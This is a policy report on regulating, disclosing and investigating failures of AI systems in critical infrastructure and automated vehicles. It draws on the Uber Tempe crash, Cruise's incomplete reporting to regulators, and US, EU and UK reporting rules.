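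The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a broader voluntary framework in November 2024. Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) says it sets out roles for cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure owners, among others. DHS encouraged developers to support independent assessments of higher-risk models, and infrastructure owners to be open with the public about using AI to provide services. WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) reported that DHS intended to keep updating the framework, but its current status is unclear. The law firm Alston & Bird says DHS designed it partly to complement Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

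### What the nuclear regulators have concluded

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their controls and compare instruments when a reading looks wrong. The joint nuclear paper points out that they can't do this with a black-box model, so they may rely on it too much or too little.

The paper sorts AI systems by how independently they act and how much harm a failure could do. Systems that act with little supervision and could seriously affect safety, such as software that optimises a reactor's control and protection, are the most difficult because nobody may have time to check their output. But a modest advisory tool can also cause trouble indirectly. In the paper's example, AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown may require the reactor's protection system to respond.

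The regulators say that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They suggest using the simplest suitable technology and surrounding the AI with conventional systems that limit what it can do. If a company does this, a regulator will learn more from the design and tests of those limits than from millions of fitted weights. The company could then keep the weights on its own premises with little loss of safety.

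Later American work has concentrated on whether existing rules are adequate. In October 2024, the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found them generally sufficient. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that 71 of the guides had potential gaps, for example because they assume that a person will carry out a task. A staff working group ranked new regulations among its least preferred remedies. It also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. (Anyone looking for newer NRC documents should also search for "super intelligence", the term that NRC's *Super Intelligence* uses for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

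Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has worked through particular cases with companies and found no fundamental reason why the weld proposal, or another for sorting radioactive waste, would be incompatible with existing rules. Researchers it commissioned could not identify a suitable way to assure the safety and security of an AI system whose failure would have significant consequences, but they thought many applications could succeed alongside conventional technology.

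ONR also warns that suppliers' intellectual property claims can make it harder for a nuclear company to get evidence about a model or its training data. The nuclear company remains legally accountable whatever the supplier withholds. It should therefore agree on access to this evidence before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

### Registration under the AI Act

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a public EU database before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the documents they need, which include the declaration of conformity and electronic instructions for use. Providers of high-risk safety components for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure register them at national level instead, under the European Commission's *Article 49*.

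The Act puts police and migration systems in a restricted section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. For infrastructure, Article 49 does not specify what a national entry must contain or who may read it. A government could therefore keep its register secret, or publish the purpose of each system and withhold the rest.

Whether the grid adviser needs an entry depends on how authorities classify it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) is not binding, and its public consultation ended in June. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats software that looks for anomalies in critical grid functions as high-risk, but not software that forecasts demand while separate systems handle safety. The final version may differ because the Commission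 issued the draft before the EU adopted its new definition of a safety component in July.

Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk infrastructure AI only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law. That organisation need not tell its supplier about the designation and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. A supplier that receives no such request may not realise that the Act's high-risk duties apply.

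Under Article 49, a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption for systems posing no significant risk must still register the system, but the rule sending infrastructure systems to a national register mentions only high-risk ones. Read literally, this has the odd result that an exempt grid tool would appear in the public database but a high-risk one would not. McCann FitzGerald expects few infrastructure systems to qualify for the exemption, so this may seldom happen.

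### The case for telling the public more

People cannot choose a different electricity grid or water main, and they have no right under Article 86 to an explanation when high-risk AI contributes to cutting off their supply. They depend on others to check these systems, and a regulator with few AI specialists may miss errors that an outside researcher would find.

The best evidence that outside scrutiny works comes from medicine, where the Michigan study led Epic to overhaul its sepsis model. No comparable independent study is known for an AI system in a grid control room, waterworks or nuclear plant, so the benefit for infrastructure is inferred from medicine.

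There is better evidence that partial disclosure is practical. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* describes a shared inventory of the regulator's own AI uses that leaves out classified and sensitive ones. ONR named the companies in its trials and described what the AI would do. These examples show that an agency can disclose a system's purpose while withholding sensitive details, but neither covers software running a live plant.

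### The case for telling only regulators

Confidential disclosure gives a regulator the line limits, thresholds and failure conditions it needs without giving them to an attacker. WaterISAC, a security body for the water industry, warns in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. The nine agencies behind the CISA document have access to intelligence that outsiders lack, so their warning about engineering data should be taken seriously. But the CISA document does not describe an attack that succeeded because someone had published details of an AI model.

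This approach also depends on whether the regulator can use what it receives. ONR reports that the skills needed to judge AI suppliers are scarce in the nuclear industry, and the NRC's working group found that reviewers lack a standard for judging completeness. No published study shows how often confidential review catches a faulty AI system, though neither finding shows that it fails.

For infrastructure, the evidence on both sides consists mainly of official advice, a few trials and TenneT's accounts of one tool. It is much thinner than in medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials and tested products on hundreds of thousands of patient visits, or in transport, where investigations and recalls leave a public record. It is strong enough to justify withholding line limits and live plans, which have an obvious use in an attack, but not to justify hiding a tool's existence, purpose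 or overall error rate.

Companies could run tests to decide whether to withhold the less obvious items. A grid company could build an isolated copy of its control system and hire two security teams to attack it. One team would receive only the proposed public description, and the other would also receive the item in dispute, such as the list of substations. If the extra information did not help the attackers in repeated trials with different teams, the company would have much less reason to keep it secret.

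## Investigating an accident and reporting what was found

After an accident, investigators need many of the details that a company would normally keep to itself, such as what its software detected and how hard it could brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, has published such details for several automated cars. A typical investigation of this kind has five steps:

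1. Preserve the data. Copy the logs before new entries overwrite them, keep the exact software version, and ask outsiders for what they hold, such as phone records or footage from a passing bus. Nobody should update the system first.
2. Rebuild the timeline. Put every record on one clock and check the sources against each other.
3. Find out what the system detected, what it predicted and what it did in response. Do the same for anyone supervising it.
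4. Test alternatives by replaying the event with one thing changed, such as a newer version of the software.
5. Publish the findings, the evidence for each, and the questions that remain open.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators should put recorded data ahead of witness accounts. A Tesla drove into a house at more than 110 km/h and killed someone inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that, according to the car's data, he had turned the software on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. These findings are preliminary, and the pedal data can't show why he pressed it.

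### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's records.

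| Seconds before impact | Speed, km/h | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
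| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | The driver turns the wheel |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. Without them, it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

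A delay built into the braking used up most of the remaining time. When avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second before acting, without alerting the driver. Uber had added this wait, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

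Removing only the delay would not have reduced the impact speed much. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h. More time was lost earlier, during the four seconds when the software failed to predict that she was crossing.

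The driver told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but other records contradicted her.

| Finding | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her | The software's log, which Uber played back at the NTSB's request |
| The software held back braking for one second | Its log of planned and completed actions, and Uber's description of the design |
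| The driver looked down for five of the last six seconds | A camera facing the driver |
| Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip | Streaming companies' records, which the police obtained |
| She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes | The tablet's own log |
| Uber's speed data were reliable | Volvo's separate recorders, which had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data |
| An attentive driver could have seen the woman in time | Tests at the scene under the same lighting, combined with her recorded positions |

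Two of these records could have misled an investigator who had nothing else. The video from the forward-facing camera makes the road look much darker than it was. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable, but in the tests a police officer could see a person there from 194 metres away. The speed data show the car slowing before the collision, which could look like a reaction to her, but the software's log shows that it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route.

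The NTSB also considered two simulations. In Uber's, the company's September 2018 software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and stopped the car in time. Volvo simulated the car's standard emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Both companies had an interest in a good result, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The results are good evidence that a better design was possible, but weaker evidence of how often it would have worked.

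The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. The driver was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, so anyone who watched the footage from an ordinary shift might have noticed the habit. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever checked her footage.

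The software's written labels made this reconstruction much easier. A newer car may use one neural network to turn camera images into steering commands, without producing a label such as "bicycle". Investigators would then have to replay the stored images through the same network.

### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the event as a side-on collision, and the taxi pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

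Cruise had a recording of all this, and some of its staff knew about the dragging by the next day. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), they did not tell the colleagues who were about to brief regulators, and those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to Luu's notes on the firm's findings, internet problems interfered with the video in all but one of the meetings. The firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023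 collision* quotes the firm's finding that staff "did not verbally point out these facts", even when officials could not see the video properly.

Luu's notes include the complaint from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. InsideEVs describes the complaint from the state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis.

| Authority | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | It saw only part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency | Suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 |
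| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise left out the dragging and supplied no video | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Cruise's early crash reports left out the dragging | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties, under a consent order of September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | Cruise filed a false report | $500,000 fine in November 2024, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

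One sentence in the first written report stating that the car had started moving again with the woman beneath it would have prevented most of this. Regulators should therefore ask for a written account of everything the vehicle did until it finally stopped, and use the video to check it.

The law firm's work was thorough, but Cruise and GM were both its clients. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Publication was also not entirely voluntary. Cruise released the findings on 25 January 2024, after a judge had ordered it to submit them to the utilities commission by 30 January (Cruise, 2024).

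### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no collision.

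This happened eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its software to fix the problem. The update may have worked as intended, since the car stopped at first, but it could not prevent the worker from giving the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It would need to know what the worker could see on the screen, how long the worker had to answer, and why the software accepted the answer if the car's cameras had detected the stop arms. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

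Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total is not public. Readers therefore can't tell whether "most" means 4 of 6 incidents or 40 of 60.

### Medical accidents

There is no known public investigation like the one in Tempe of a death or injury involving medical AI. The nearest equivalent in the US is the FDA's database of adverse events involving medical devices, as reported by manufacturers, hospitals and others. The FDA warns that a report does not prove that the device caused the harm. It also warns that the database can't be used to calculate failure rates, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how often each device is used.

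An adverse-event report starts with someone suspecting the device. A nurse may notice at once if a pump delivers ten times the right dose, but if an AI system fails to flag a patient with sepsis, staff see only a patient who became very ill and may never ask what score the system gave. An independent investigator could start from a patient's death and check every system involved in the patient's care.

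The standard form has fields for the device's name and model, what happened, and what the manufacturer concluded. It has none for the score, the patient data behind it or the hospital's alert threshold, though someone can put these in the description. Few doctors would have this information to hand. Some clinical software is not legally a medical device, so its makers have no duty to report.

Healthcare can have independent investigators, as it does in England. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines risks to patients there without assigning blame, and the law protects most of what staff tell it from disclosure. Under these rules, a nurse asked why she ignored an alert could be more likely to answer honestly.

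### Reporting duties

Most investigations depend on somebody reporting the accident. The American reporting rules for automated driving are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. The table compares them with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices.

| | NHTSA's order | Article 73, AI Act | FDA device reporting |
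|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Vehicle and equipment makers and operators named in the order | Providers of high-risk systems | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| Main trigger | A crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag fires, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to; for manufacturers, also a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again |
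| Deadline | 5 days; the 15th of the next month for less serious crashes of fully automated systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for hospitals |
| Made public | Most of each report | The Act does not require publication of individual reports | Edited reports in a searchable database |

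NHTSA's reporting trigger is the easiest to apply because it depends on facts such as whether an airbag deployed, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the software was at fault. Under the other two sets of rules, someone has to suspect a connection between the system and the harm, which is difficult when the system failed by doing nothing. A company that reports late or untruthfully to NHTSA can be fined up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

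However, NHTSA's order covers only crashes, which it defines as involving physical contact. Waymo had to report that one of its cars hit a pupil in Santa Monica because the pupil was on foot, even though the NTSB recorded only minor injuries. The order did not require a report on the school bus incident in Austin, where several children could have been hit. That incident came to light because the school district complained and the bus had its own cameras.

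In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses to its reporting order because of the extra work for companies. This is a reasonable objection to reporting every near miss, since cars often brake hard for harmless reasons. It is much weaker for a short list of serious events, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving through a red light. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to add such a list.

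The 2025 version also no longer requires makers of driver-assistance systems to report a crash merely because the car was towed away, a change Consumer Reports objected to. It still requires reports of these crashes for fully automated cars.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items most likely to show whether the software contributed: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its permitted operating conditions, and the description of what happened. Some companies disclose a good deal anyway. In a description from October 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo withheld the date and street names but explained how a truck's trailer scraped the stationary car. Hill and Parkinson (2026) examined federal records of Tesla crashes for *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal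 crashes*, but redactions limited what they could learn. The records listed the systems as engaged, which under the order can mean at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and, as the Katy crash shows, is little evidence of the cause.

Article 73 will have little practical effect before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It does not cover cars, and for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries under the device regulation. It would cover a high-risk tool that advises grid operators, but a blackout fixed within hours may be serious without being "irreversible". The provider could then argue that it has to report the blackout only if someone was also injured or property was seriously damaged.

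The article does contain one rule worth copying elsewhere. After a serious incident, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Software companies often fix a fault within hours, and without this rule the fix could destroy the evidence.

### Practising on staged accidents

Marina Jirotka and Alan Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, also led a British research project called RoboTIPS that developed a method for investigating robot accidents. Researchers stage an accident with a real robot, and volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators interview the witnesses and examine the robot's black box to work out what happened.

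In a scenario researchers described in 2020, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on her floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help but didn't. Bruises on her legs suggest that it ran into her. It might have knocked her over, or she might have fallen first and the robot then failed to recognise her on the floor. Her injuries fit both explanations, but the order of events in the robot's log could show which is correct.

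In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the researchers know the true cause and can check whether the investigators found it. The researchers could also give one team the log and another only the witnesses, to measure how much the recorder helps. No such comparison is known to have been published, so the project's main results so far are a workable procedure and the draft recorder standard. Volunteers who know that nobody was hurt have no reason to hide anything, though, and the exercise does not involve company lawyers, who played a large part in the Cruise case.

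### The case for independent investigators

Winfield and his colleagues argue that accidents involving robots should have investigators like those in aviation. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Aviation investigators are independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, and they publish their findings so that other companies can learn from them.

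An investigator's independence from the regulator matters because the regulator's decisions may have contributed to the accident. In the Tempe case, the NTSB criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and recommended, among other things, that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. The NTSB cannot impose a rule, so NHTSA could decide how to reply (NHTSA, 2020). The NTSB's influence comes from publishing recommendations that a regulator must answer in public.

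The most practical objection is that investigations take too much time and money. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and no agency could do the same for every minor collision or disputed alert. An agency could investigate the cases that are most serious or most likely to recur, and leave the rest to companies and regulators. Britain has taken this approach for driverless cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate selected incidents to find out how to reduce risk, without establishing blame or liability.

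Companies also worry that whatever they tell an investigator will be used against them in court. American law partly addresses this by barring the NTSB's conclusions from civil lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the underlying facts, and prosecutors can still bring charges, as they did against the driver in Tempe, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A company's lawyers may still advise it to say little, so investigators need the legal power to demand data, and people who speak openly need protection.

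Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing findings. The NTSB published the sequence of classifications, the one-second delay and the braking limits without releasing Uber's source code. Other developers could learn from these details to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and Uber gave up little that a competitor could have used. An investigator may need to examine the code or the fitted weights in private, but the public usually needs only an account of what the system did and why it failed.

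Even an independent investigator depends on the company's help. The NTSB built its timeline from a playback that Uber supplied, and the companies involved usually take part in the investigation as formal parties because they understand the system best. In Tempe, investigators could check Uber's speed data against Volvo's recorders, but they had no outside record to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. Future investigators could rely less on trusting the company if companies had to deposit hashes of their logs with an outside body.
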